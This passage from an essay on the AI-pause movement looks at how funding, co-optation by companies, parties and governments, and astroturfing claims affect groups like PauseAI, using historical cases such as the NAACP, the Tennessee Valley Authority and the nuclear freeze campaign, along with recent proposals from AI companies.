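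That adds to the case for changing PauseAI's name, which some commenters had already made during the dispute with PauseAI US. A distinctive name would reach people who never read a press statement. It wouldn't satisfy Weiss-Blatt, however, because she objects to the warning that AI may soon kill everyone, and PauseAI can't withdraw that warning without giving up its main reason for wanting a pause.

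## How does funding change a grassroots movement?

When da Rui and Fournes appealed for donations in June 2026, PauseAI had run its protests, chapters and conferences for three years on less than $600,000 in total. By their count, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, faster than PauseAI could take them in. They thought a lack of money was holding the group back, since plenty of people were already worried about AI.

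### Why grievance isn't enough

Resource mobilisation theory assumes that every society has enough discontent to support a movement, and focuses on who supplies the money, labour and organisation. McCarthy and Zald (1977) proposed this approach in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*. Many sociologists had thought that people protested when they were suffering and agreed on the cause, but McCarthy and Zald pointed to studies that had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they protested.

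One example is the campaign for Medicare, public health insurance for older Americans. The bill was already before Congress, and the American Medical Association was claiming that old people had no complaints about their care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, then organised older people to support the bill. They did need money for medical care, but the unions' staff started the campaign, not the patients.

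McCarthy and Zald distinguish a movement's adherents, who agree with its aims, from an organisation's constituents, who give it time or money. The two groups can differ greatly in size. PauseAI UK once counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turned up when asked.

Some of a movement's supporters would gain directly if it won. Others, whom McCarthy and Zald call conscience constituents, support a cause that won't benefit them, as white Northerners did in the civil rights movement. As a country gets richer, more people can afford to give this way, so organisations can form on behalf of people too poor to fund their own. McCarthy and Zald also assumed that an organisation puts its survival first. If so, a group that depends on conscience constituents' money has a reason to do what its donors like, even when the people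 it speaks for would choose something else.

Donors who fear extinction don't quite fit this scheme, because they expect to benefit from a pause like everyone else. But their grievance may still differ from the volunteers'. If about half of recruits care more about other harms, as the PauseAI Australia director guessed, and the largest donors care mainly about extinction, funding will shift the group's focus towards extinction risk. That would help PauseAI keep to one demand, but many volunteers would be working on something that isn't their main concern.

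McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and drew mostly on American left-wing organisations. The theory gives reasons to expect outside money to affect movements, but other researchers had to find out how.

### Did foundations tame the civil rights movement?

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared foundation grants to the Black movement between 1953 and 1980 with the course of the protests, to test two opposing ideas about outside money. McCarthy and Zald had suggested that professional organisations and their patrons now start movements, in which case the grants should have come before the civil rights protests. The other idea was that foundations use money to control movements, which would mean the grants caused the protests to decline.

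The large grants came after the protests, so foundations had not started the movement. Most of the money went to moderate and professional organisations, not to the groups of students and churchgoers that had led the unrest. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that foundations had steered the movement towards litigation, lobbying and other conventional methods, but had not caused the protests to decline. A later study by Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, which ran to 1990, called foundation patronage "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism", according to the essay *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*.

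The essay itself is more suspicious of foundations. It notes that two of them began funding the Highlander Center's voter education work in the South in 1953, two years before the Montgomery bus boycott. Highlander later trained civil rights leaders. These grants were small compared with later funding, but a small grant may matter more when a movement has almost nothing, and annual totals would not show that.

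Grants that follow protest can still make a movement more moderate. A foundation may wait until there is unrest and then fund the organisations it finds least alarming, a pattern Haines also found when he traced donations to moderate groups. The Ford Foundation's civil rights grants in the late 1960s favoured established organisations in education and law, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Such grants can change a movement even if no group changes its views, because the legal groups can hire staff and the protest groups can't, so legal groups make up more of the movement after ten years.

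### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis (2019) argues that one funder changed what the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) worked on. In the early 1920s, the NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. It is now best known for the lawsuits against segregated schools that led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

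The funder was the Garland Fund, a small foundation with radical aims that opened in 1922. Charles Garland, a Harvard student, had refused an inheritance of about $1 million, but Roger Baldwin, who founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away. Garland told the fund's directors not to use grants to control anyone's policy. Their first grants to the NAACP, of $2,500 and $865.50, paid to publicize a bill against lynching.

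Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they mentioned racial violence, education, labour and voting. Racial violence was mentioned most often every year until 1931, and then mentions of education rose sharply.

By then the Fund no longer took applications. In May 1929 its directors had decided to back only projects that they or their committees sponsored. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black director, had advised the Fund to make the campaign against lynching its first spending priority and school funding its last. The committee's 1929 plan asked for roughly $300,000 for the NAACP, but its smallest item was $10,000 for the campaign against lynching. The 1930 plan, for $100,000, covered schools, railway cars, juries and housing, but not lynching.

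Francis's most persuasive evidence is a set of letters from March 1930. Morris Ernst, a director of the Garland Fund, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was slow to send cost estimates. White replied that he found Ernst's wishes hazy, but that if Ernst spelled them out, "I will give you what you want." Two weeks later he sent a draft, saying he had "no pride of authorship". Francis thinks White gave in because he had no choice. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported the NAACP, and no donor had given it $1,000 or more.

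The legal historian John Fabian Witt used to argue almost the reverse, that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund. Johnson sat on the three-man committee that drew up the plan, and the directors passed it by six votes to five. Baldwin was among the opponents, so it is hard to treat the Fund as having a single aim. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, Witt (2025) now thinks that each side changed the other, which he calls "mutual remaking".

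The size and timing of the payments also raise doubts. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) reports that the Fund paid barely $30,000 after the stock market crash. The shrinking budget reduced the plan from four subjects to two, and in 1934 the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, chose to concentrate on education. The NAACP and its legal arm continued the school cases until 1954, long after the Fund had closed. Pressure from a funder can't explain the work in those later years, though by then the NAACP had built its legal staff around such cases.

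Other scholars think the organisation followed the available money to survive. Francis accepts this as part of the story but objects to treating a bargain between a poor Black organisation and rich white patrons as an ordinary business decision. Her count of the minutes is weaker evidence than the letters, because a board that has just received money for school cases will naturally discuss schools. The letters show that the Fund's wishes shaped the proposal and that White resented this influence, but they can't show that lynching would have stayed at the top of the agenda without the grant, since nobody else was offering to pay for that work.

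Witt also notes that the Fund had almost no staff and relied on what its directors knew, and they knew most about the groups they belonged to. A growing share of its grants went to projects that insiders sponsored. AI safety, too, is a small field where funders and campaigners often know one another, so a well-connected group may get money ahead of a better one.

### What the AI groups live on

| Group | Latest sign of its budget | Known sources of money |
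|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 in three years, to June 2026 | Future of Life Institute, other donors |
| PauseAI US | Three employees in mid-2026 | Gifts from the public, including through online appeals |
| ControlAI | About ten times PauseAI's | Not stated alongside that estimate |
| Humans in Control | No total in its public appeal | Small recurring gifts and larger commitments |
| Irreplaceable | No annual accounts yet | Too new to have filed any |

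Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, described ControlAI's budget as "an order of magnitude above ours". If PauseAI spends $200,000 to $300,000 a year, ControlAI would have roughly $2 million to $3 million, though this is a guess based on an ally's remark. Such a gap would be typical of philanthropy. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) describes mainstream foundations as more interested in persuading elites than in "fostering mass engagement", and ControlAI mostly tries to persuade legislators.

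In its funding appeal, PauseAI set out what it would do with three budgets. With $300,000 a year, it could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. About $1 million would pay for two regional organisers, directors of policy, operations and fundraising, and new chapters in Asia. With $3.5 million, it would hire five regional organisers and start buying advertising. ControlAI may already have close to $3.5 million, though that figure is a guess.

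When a reader asked how PauseAI had told volunteers that the money might run out in October, Fournes answered that PauseAI was being open with them but didn't want to alarm them more than necessary. This is a difficult balance because chapter leaders who give up their evenings should know whether the website and training will still exist at Christmas, but the news might persuade them to quit.

Some of the money behind PauseAI, a volunteer movement, originally came from one very rich donor. Its main known funder, the Future of Life Institute, got much of its wealth from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the institute cryptocurrency that turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

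### Should a group take money from AI company staff?

Many people who work for AI companies own shares in them, and some want to donate part of that wealth to work on reducing AI risk. In the discussion of PauseAI's appeal, one donor was looking for causes that would "not shortly be inundated with Anthropic money".

A group that gets $400,000 of its $1 million budget from employees of one AI company has a financial reason not to succeed. If it wins a pause and the company's shares lose half their value, those gifts will probably shrink. The money may have a larger effect on everyday choices, such as leading the group to hold its next march at a rival company's office. The donors needn't ask for this, or even want it, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the choice was a favour or a sound tactical decision. Rivals could also accuse the group of doing the first company's work.

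Movements still have good reasons to accept donations from AI company employees. An employee who fears what her company is building may be as sincere as any volunteer, and her donation does not come from her employer. Refusing such donations could also leave more of the field's money with groups that never criticise the companies.

As a compromise, Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. This excludes the people with the most power over the companies, but not everyone with a large financial stake in them. An early engineer can own more shares than a finance chief who joined last year. A limit on how much of the budget may come from any one company's staff would address this more directly.

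PauseAI's June appeal set no such limit. The donor who worried about Anthropic money thinks PauseAI US may not need one, because Elmore's attacks on Anthropic employees would put them off giving. That is a guess about donors rather than a rule, and it would be wrong if one wealthy employee agreed with Elmore.

### How much control does each kind of donor get?

A donor's influence depends mostly on what would happen if the money stopped. A group that charges members $30 a year needs 10,000 of them to cover a $300,000 budget, so it will hardly notice when one leaves. If a foundation provides $200,000 of that budget, the group loses two-thirds of its money when the foundation leaves. PauseAI wanted $1 million partly to hire a fundraiser, so that it would be "never again one grant away from closing".

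Dues can spread control of a group more widely than other funding, especially if paying members get a vote. But they raise little money until a group is large. PauseAI France, which PauseAI calls its first self-sustaining chapter, had just over 100 paying members in June. At $30 each, their dues would total about $3,000, so unless its dues are very high, the chapter must be paying its staff from other income.

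Small gifts are quicker to collect because donors don't have to join anything. Each donor has almost no control, but together they can influence the group, because its leaders learn which messages bring in money. Elmore's supporters believe that confrontation attracts donations. If they are right, a group that depends on small gifts will be tempted to become more confrontational, even if it loses allies in government as a result.

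Large grants can pay for a team within weeks, and for basics such as a database of supporters. They also give the funder's suggestions unusual weight. The Forge, a magazine for organisers, published one organiser's account of a request that involved standing on a bridge with a sign reading "Immigrants Mow Our Lawns". The organiser thought it was a terrible idea but knew that the funding paid for their job. Local campaigners had plans they thought would work better.

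The terms of a grant can reduce a funder's control. The Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, wanted foundations to give Black organisations block grants and leave the work to them. He distrusted grants that required cooperation with a white board. The committee that oversaw the Garland Fund's grant had three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP. A grant for several years also helps, because the funder can't threaten to withdraw it every year. Humans in Control is asking its larger donors for multi-year commitments.

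### Is the movement manufactured?

In September 2026 protesters marched outside the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, treated the march as the product of an organised scare. In an astroturf campaign, an interest organises and pays for activity that it presents as spontaneous. T-shirts are poor evidence of astroturfing, since protesters could buy a few dozen themselves for less than most people's monthly rent.

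The sociologist Edward Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) studies the consultants whom companies, trade associations and advocacy groups pay to find members of the public who will write to politicians or speak at hearings. The consultants often look for people who already lean towards the client's position and are used to taking part in politics. Many people in a paid campaign can therefore be sincere. The campaign deceives the public when it hides its sponsor, invents supporters or pressures people into taking part.

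Walker's work suggests checking who started a campaign, who makes its decisions, whether it discloses who pays for it, and whether participants can object. Two older corporate campaigns are useful comparisons. Walmart backed Working Families for Wal-Mart from 2005, with help from a public relations firm. In 2015, Uber used its app to get New York customers to email city officials opposing a limit on its cars.

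| Campaign | Who started it | Who decides | Does it say who pays? | Can participants object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | An entrepreneur, then volunteers | Paid executives and a board | Partly: a total and a main funder | Yes, but they can't vote leaders out |
| Humans in Control | Its founder, Vael Gates | Mainly paid staff | Partly: rules on gifts, but no total | Volunteers lead teams, with no stated vote on strategy |
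| Working Families for Wal-Mart | Walmart and its consultants | The same | Not always: a blog hid that the campaign paid for its authors' trip | Little sign of it |
| Uber in New York | Uber | Uber | Yes, the request was in its own app | Only by ignoring the request |

PauseAI's origins are mostly grassroots. Volunteers ran protests for more than two years before it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, though the idea of a pause came from the institute's open letter. Neither safety group gives its volunteers much formal power, and in that respect they resemble the corporate campaigns. Uber's campaign was more open about its sponsor than many charities are, but Uber's customers had no part in planning it.

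Professional campaigns should be judged by the same standard whichever side they are on. ControlAI buys advertising, and so does Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the pro-industry political action committee Leading the Future, which announced a $10 million advertising campaign in 2025. Being run by professionals does not make either campaign astroturf, but passing off hired supporters as a spontaneous crowd would. American law lets non-profits such as Build American AI and Humans in Control's two organisations keep their donors' names from the public, so voluntary disclosure matters for all of them.

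Participants' power matters because people can appear in a campaign without having any say in it. McCarthy and Zald predicted that a group funded by isolated donors is more likely to recruit the people affected "for strategic purposes" than for the organisation's work, according to AcaWiki's *Resource mobilization and social movements*. For example, an AI campaign might invite an illustrator who has lost her job to speak at a rally but never ask her what the campaign should demand.

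Still, the Medicare campaign would have failed the test of who started it, even though the older people in it needed help with their medical bills. Wealthy donors can pay for organisers and posters without inventing the worry that brings people out. One sign that the worry is real is that people carry on when funding is uncertain, as PauseAI's French and British chapters did when they marched in November.

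## How do companies, parties and governments take over a movement's cause?

A movement that funds itself can still lose control of its cause. A government can invite its leaders in but change nothing, and an industry can reshape the rules the movement wanted. A political party can absorb its supporters, and a legislature can pass a version of its demand that leaves out most of the substance. Those who do this often sincerely agree with part of what the movement wants.

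### What the Tennessee Valley Authority gave away

The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Its leaders promised to work through local people and institutions. Selznick studied the agency from the inside in 1942 and 1943.

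Selznick defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to it. In formal co-optation, the organisation shares the work or appearance of authority but keeps the power. For example, county farmers' associations helped to run the Tennessee Valley Authority's fertiliser trials but had little say over the programme's aims. Formal co-optation is close to what Gamson called co-optation, in which a group gains acceptance but no new advantages.

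In Selznick's other kind, informal co-optation, an organisation gives real influence to outsiders strong enough to harm it. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby for better-off farmers. The TVA gained their political protection but changed its policies under their influence. It favoured established farmers over tenants, gave Black colleges almost no part in the work, and opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help the rural poor. It also abandoned a plan to keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

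Selznick studied one agency, and other scholars have explained its history differently. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis, puts more weight on political conflict during the New Deal and on outright domination. But his distinction between formal and real influence is still useful for judging an invitation to advise a government. A seat on an advisory panel might give PauseAI only formal influence, while AI companies get real influence because the government needs their engineers and access to their models. PauseAI would gain little from the seat unless ministers would lose something if it left.

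### Bootleggers, Baptists and railroads

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because legal shops had to close. Yandle argued that regulation lasts best when it has both kinds of supporter, even if they never meet, because one supplies a respectable reason and the other has money at stake.

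One of his examples was an American rule that made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep their customers. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023. He called people who fear extinction the Baptists, and company heads who would profit from barriers to new competitors the bootleggers.

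The Interstate Commerce Commission is the usual example of an agency that ended up serving the industry it regulated. Congress created it in 1887 after years of complaints from farmers and merchants about railroad charges. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railroad executives had wanted federal regulation too. They were losing money in price wars, and their private agreements to share traffic kept breaking down.

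Kolko's critics pointed out that the 1887 Act banned those agreements, which the railroads wanted Congress to legalise. It also restricted charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. The commission was hardly serving the railroads' interests if, as Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), it later refused so many fare and freight increases that it starved them of investment.

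Kolko's critics, including Martin, have the better case on the early years, but the commission later did protect established firms. In 1935 Congress gave it power over long-distance road haulage, which was taking business from the railroads. New hauliers then needed its permission to enter the market, and existing ones could object. After Congress loosened these rules in 1980, the number of licensed hauliers roughly doubled within a decade. So a law that at first constrains an industry can come to protect it fifty years later, long after the farmers who demanded the law have stopped paying attention. A licensing system for advanced AI could also end up protecting established companies if only the largest could afford to comply.

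### Why the antiwar protesters went home

A party can draw away a movement's supporters without changing any rules. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas watched this happen to the American campaign against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), they collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators between 2007 and 2009. They ran the surveys at 27 protests and interviewed 40 of the movement's leaders, according to *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan press release.

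In January 2009, the month Barack Obama took office, 37 per cent of antiwar protesters were Democrats. By November, 19 per cent were, while the share who supported third parties had risen from 16 to 34 per cent. Obama had meanwhile sent more troops to Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas concluded that many Democrats had been marching mainly against a Republican president and were satisfied by their party's victory, even though the wars continued.

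The crowds also shrank. The largest protest in the study drew over 100,000 people in January 2007, but by October 2009 protests were drawing hundreds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Econlib (2011). The report said the Democrats' share fell from about 50 to 20 per cent. Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement* gives similar figures from the researchers' later book.

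On these numbers, Democrats can't have been the only people who left. If Democrats made up half of a crowd of 100,000 and a fifth of a later crowd of 500, their number fell from 50,000 to 100. Everyone else fell from 50,000 to 400, a drop of more than 99 per cent. Heaney and Rojas attribute part of the wider decline to the Democrats' departure, which broke up the movement's largest coalition and left smaller, more radical groups to organise alone. They also accept that activists were exhausted and that money was short after the financial crisis.

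Some Democrats may have stopped protesting because they thought they had won. Obama had promised to leave Iraq, and the last troops left in December 2011, on a timetable the previous administration had agreed. But he had also promised to send more troops to Afghanistan, so people who opposed both wars had good reason to keep protesting.

Humans in Control could face the same problem in early 2029, when it wants the new president to act on AI, because the winner's supporters may feel their work is finished.

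### How Congress diluted the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a pause campaign, because it asked two rival powers to simultaneously stop building something dangerous. In April 1980, Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, published a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking for a moratorium by the United States alone, and she persuaded them that most of the public would support a mutual one.

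The nuclear freeze campaign began locally. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a freeze in November 1980 backed it. In March 1982, 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont also backed it. That autumn, voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. Support averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983.

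Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes 1982 memos in which President Reagan's staff discussed how to respond to the nuclear freeze movement. One aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration would not co-opt much of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". Another, Red Cavaney, advised against mocking people whose views might have strong moral roots. Reagan began to say that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, though he also claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign.

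Congress then had two freeze proposals to choose from. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield proposed an immediate freeze. A rival resolution, which Reagan endorsed, proposed a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. This sounded more ambitious, but it let the United States keep building weapons during the talks. In August 1982 the House of Representatives chose the rival resolution by 204 votes to 202, as Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) reported in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress.

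Supporters tried again in 1983, after gaining seats in the midterm elections. In March they defeated, by 215 votes to 209, an amendment that would have let Reagan choose between the freeze and his own plan, according to *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. Opponents kept the debate going for nearly two months and added one qualification after another, and the text grew from 16 lines to 152.

Just before the final vote, they won their most important change by 221 votes to 203. Under it, negotiators would set a deadline for arms reductions, and both sides in the debate agreed that the freeze would lapse if the two countries missed it, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The House then passed the resolution by 278 votes to 149. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* shows how far the resolution had moved from Forsberg's proposal.

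| Forsberg's proposal, 1980 | House resolution, May 1983 |
|---|---|
| Stop now | Negotiators should seek an immediate freeze but also decide "when and how" to achieve one |
| No new weapons | Modernisation can continue until both countries ratify an agreement |
| No production | Each side may replace old weapons one for one with the same type |
| Freeze first, then reduce | The freeze lapses if reductions don't follow in time |

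The resolution was also non-binding, and each side claimed victory. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed the amendment on reductions but called the text "internally inconsistent" and refused to support it. Soon afterwards Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and in November the Senate rejected the resolution.

By then Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. Maar argues that the plan took over the movement's moral ground by promising to make nuclear weapons useless. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the election. Press coverage declined, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group.

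The political scientist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, attributes this decline to how governments respond. A movement grows around a demand simple enough for a placard. When officials start talks or soften their language, the demand seems less urgent and people with busy lives stop coming to meetings, so Meyer thinks a partial response makes further protest harder. He also argues that arms control has protected the arms race. After a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the number of tests rose because the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground.

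Wittner thinks the freeze eventually succeeded. By the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals, and he credits the movement with pushing Reagan towards negotiation and influencing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Meyer, too, believes the return to arms control gave Gorbachev room for reform. But so much else changed in the Soviet Union after 1985 that nobody can say how much of this the American campaign caused, whereas its failure in Congress is much easier to trace.

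An American politician could weaken the demand for a pause in the same way, by supporting one that begins only after the United States has a secure lead over China. He could then say he supports a pause while voting for every measure that speeds up AI development.

### Will more skilled people redirect the political will?

In the LessWrong discussion of PauseAI's June appeal, one commenter passed on an argument from a group chat that was generally hostile to campaigns against AI. The argument was that a mass movement creates a lot of political will, but its organisers aren't skilled enough to control how others use it. More capable political actors will therefore take it over, and there is no reason to expect them to share the organisers' goals.

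In the commenter's example, AI companies form a sham body for self-regulation and get it a place on the panel that decides which research a treaty allows. The panel then blocks everyone else's work, while the leading companies continue under an exemption for "safety research". The public believes it has won a pause, and the companies face fewer competitors. The commenter, who supports campaigning for a halt, thought this risk was worth planning for but not a reason to give up.

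One reply was that even this result might be better than an open race, because fewer companies would be competing. That depends on whether the exempt companies slow down. If they don't, the public gains very little and loses its main reason to keep campaigning.

Suppose a movement raises the chance of a real pause by *a* and the chance of a sham one by *b*. If a real pause is worth V and a sham one does harm L, the movement is worth building when *a* × V > *b* × L. If V is ten times L, for example, the movement is worth building as long as *b* is less than ten times *a*. Nobody knows these numbers, but PauseAI's replies can all be read as ways to raise *a* or lower *b*.

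PauseAI's first defence against capture is a precise demand. Da Rui and Fournes want a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it. In the discussion, PauseAI argued that a clear demand, backed by careful legal drafting, would make tampering visible. The nuclear freeze campaign only partly supports this argument. Forsberg's proposal was precise, and anyone could see how the House had changed it, but this did not prevent the changes. The campaign had been built for local organising and was unprepared for a long fight over amendments. PauseAI leaves most drafting to policy organisations, so it would need to agree with them beforehand which exemptions would make it withdraw its support.

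PauseAI also relies on having many chapters, so that nobody can capture the whole movement by winning over a few leaders. Selznick's study supports this if the chapters have their own members and money, because the colleges could bargain with the TVA, but the farmers' associations that the TVA had helped create could not. Independent groups can still fail together, though. Freeze supporters were organised in most congressional districts but couldn't protect the wording in Washington, and local antiwar groups all lost Democrats in the same year.

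The antiwar surveys strongly support PauseAI's third defence, staying nonpartisan. A movement whose members come from several parties would lose only some of them when one party won. But staying nonpartisan does not stop a company from shaping a treaty, and it is hard to do if one party adopts the cause and the other attacks it, as happened to the freeze in 1984.

The remaining reply is that the public will worry about AI whether or not PauseAI exists, so skilled politicians will have that worry to redirect anyway. This fits the railroad case well, since farmers and merchants were angry long before 1887 and the railroads would have lobbied over any law that resulted. If the same is true of AI, most of the risk of a sham already exists and *b* is small. Quiet diplomacy, the group chat's preferred alternative, also looks less safe given the TVA case, where the colleges gained their influence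 through private arrangements that few farmers knew about.

### What AI companies now propose

AI companies have started to use some of the movement's language. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

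OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gives each one a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Under an agreed limit, no model could go below a set perplexity until its developer had met the safety conditions.

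Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through practice and feedback. A company could then stay at the permitted score and still make its models much more capable. The 1963 nuclear test ban had the same weakness, since it left countries free to test underground.

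Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a stake in which measure the industry adopts, but Kaplan's objections may still be right. Campaigners can judge any eventual agreement by what it makes companies do.

| What to check | Concession | Co-optation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on plans | A company delays a system it would have built | The limit is set beyond anything it plans to build soon |
| Judge of the safeguards | A body the companies can't overrule | The companies themselves |
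| Exemptions | Narrow, and open to inspection | Broad enough to cover ordinary development |
| Penalty for a breach | Loss of the right to train or sell the model | A public explanation |
| Price for campaigners | None | They stop protesting or drop a stricter law |

OpenAI's proposal was only a few days old in early December, so it was too early to call it a concession or co-optation. Campaigners can already quote it to politicians who call a limit on AI absurd. It also comes close to what Stop the AI Race has asked of company heads, a public promise to stop if the others do. PauseAI would want much more, because an agreement between companies has no government backing and any of them could leave.

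The greater risk is that supporters relax. If Meyer is right, a voluntary agreement that slowed nobody down could still make it harder to draw people to the next march. Organisers could reduce this risk by welcoming the proposal and immediately asking for what it lacks, such as a date and an independent judge.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Companies can also put pressure on campaigners through the courts. In 2025 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop the company from changing its structure to give investors more control. In October, NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents. They included the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's main known funder, and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for a Californian AI safety law.

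Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he was having dinner. In them, OpenAI asked about Musk's involvement with Encode and requested the group's communications about the safety law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted records of everyone his organisation had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. Both men said Musk did not fund their organisations.

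Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side soon after he sued, and had not fully disclosed who paid for its work. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was secretly behind its critics. Kwon added that using a deputy to deliver papers was routine. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, disagreed publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

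Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about money. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and a company facing a lawsuit may fairly ask whether its opponent is paying for apparently independent support. The explanation is much weaker for the questions about Encode's discussions of a state law or Johnston's contacts with reporters. OpenAI could have asked only about payments from Musk and coordination with him.

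American courts give campaigners some protection against demands for their private records. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because exposure would frighten people out of joining. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California applied similar reasoning to a campaign's internal messages in a civil case. But a group has to pay a lawyer to claim this protection. If answering a subpoena took 40 hours at $500 an hour, the bill would be $20,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but 7 to 10 per cent of a year's spending for a group the size of PauseAI.

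## When does grassroots pressure change what lawmakers do?

Lawmakers who want to keep their seats need to know what voters think, but they rarely know it in detail. A poll can show that most people worry about AI without showing how many would change their vote over it. Protests and letters provide some of this information. They can also make a lawmaker fear losing the next election and give journalists a reason to cover a subject. That coverage may reach voters who had never thought about the subject.

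Lawmakers can learn more about how strongly people care from a protest or letter that took more effort. In an invented example, a member of Parliament (MP) has 20 constituents who worry mildly about AI for every committed one, whose vote depends on the issue. A ready-made email takes a minute to send, and half of the committed constituents send one, as do a tenth of the others. Only a fifth of the emails then come from committed constituents. Visiting the MP takes an afternoon. If 5 per cent of the committed constituents and 0.05 per cent of the others go, five in six visitors are committed.

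### What politicians notice about a protest

Researchers use the acronym WUNC for Tilly's list of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthy protesters behave like respectable citizens, united ones want the same thing, and committed ones make sacrifices and keep coming back. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested whether displays of WUNC persuade people in power. Wouters and Walgrave recruited 269 Belgian members of parliament, party leaders and ministers, about two-thirds of those they approached.

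Each politician watched two invented television news reports, about a minute long, on a march for a faster and more humane asylum procedure. The researchers varied the footage and commentary at random. After each report, the politicians indicated on scales from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how far they agreed with the marchers, and whether they would act on it, for example by asking a question in parliament.

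| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Interest | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, arrests | Calm march | No clear effect | +0.38 | No clear effect |
| Unity | Mixed demands | One demand | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Numbers | About 500 people | More than 5,000 | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in ten days, another planned | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

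A march that was strong on all four scored 6.4 for agreement, and one that was weak on all four scored 5.3. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. The researchers estimated that a left-wing, French-speaking asylum specialist who sympathised with asylum seekers would rate their own interest at 9.4, and that a politician who was the exact opposite would rate theirs at 3.0. But the features of the march affected politicians of all kinds by similar amounts.

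The politicians gave these answers minutes after watching a clip, and saying they might ask a question in parliament did not commit them to asking one. But most of them already had firm opinions about asylum, and Wouters and Walgrave expected protests to have more influence on newer issues, which would include AI.

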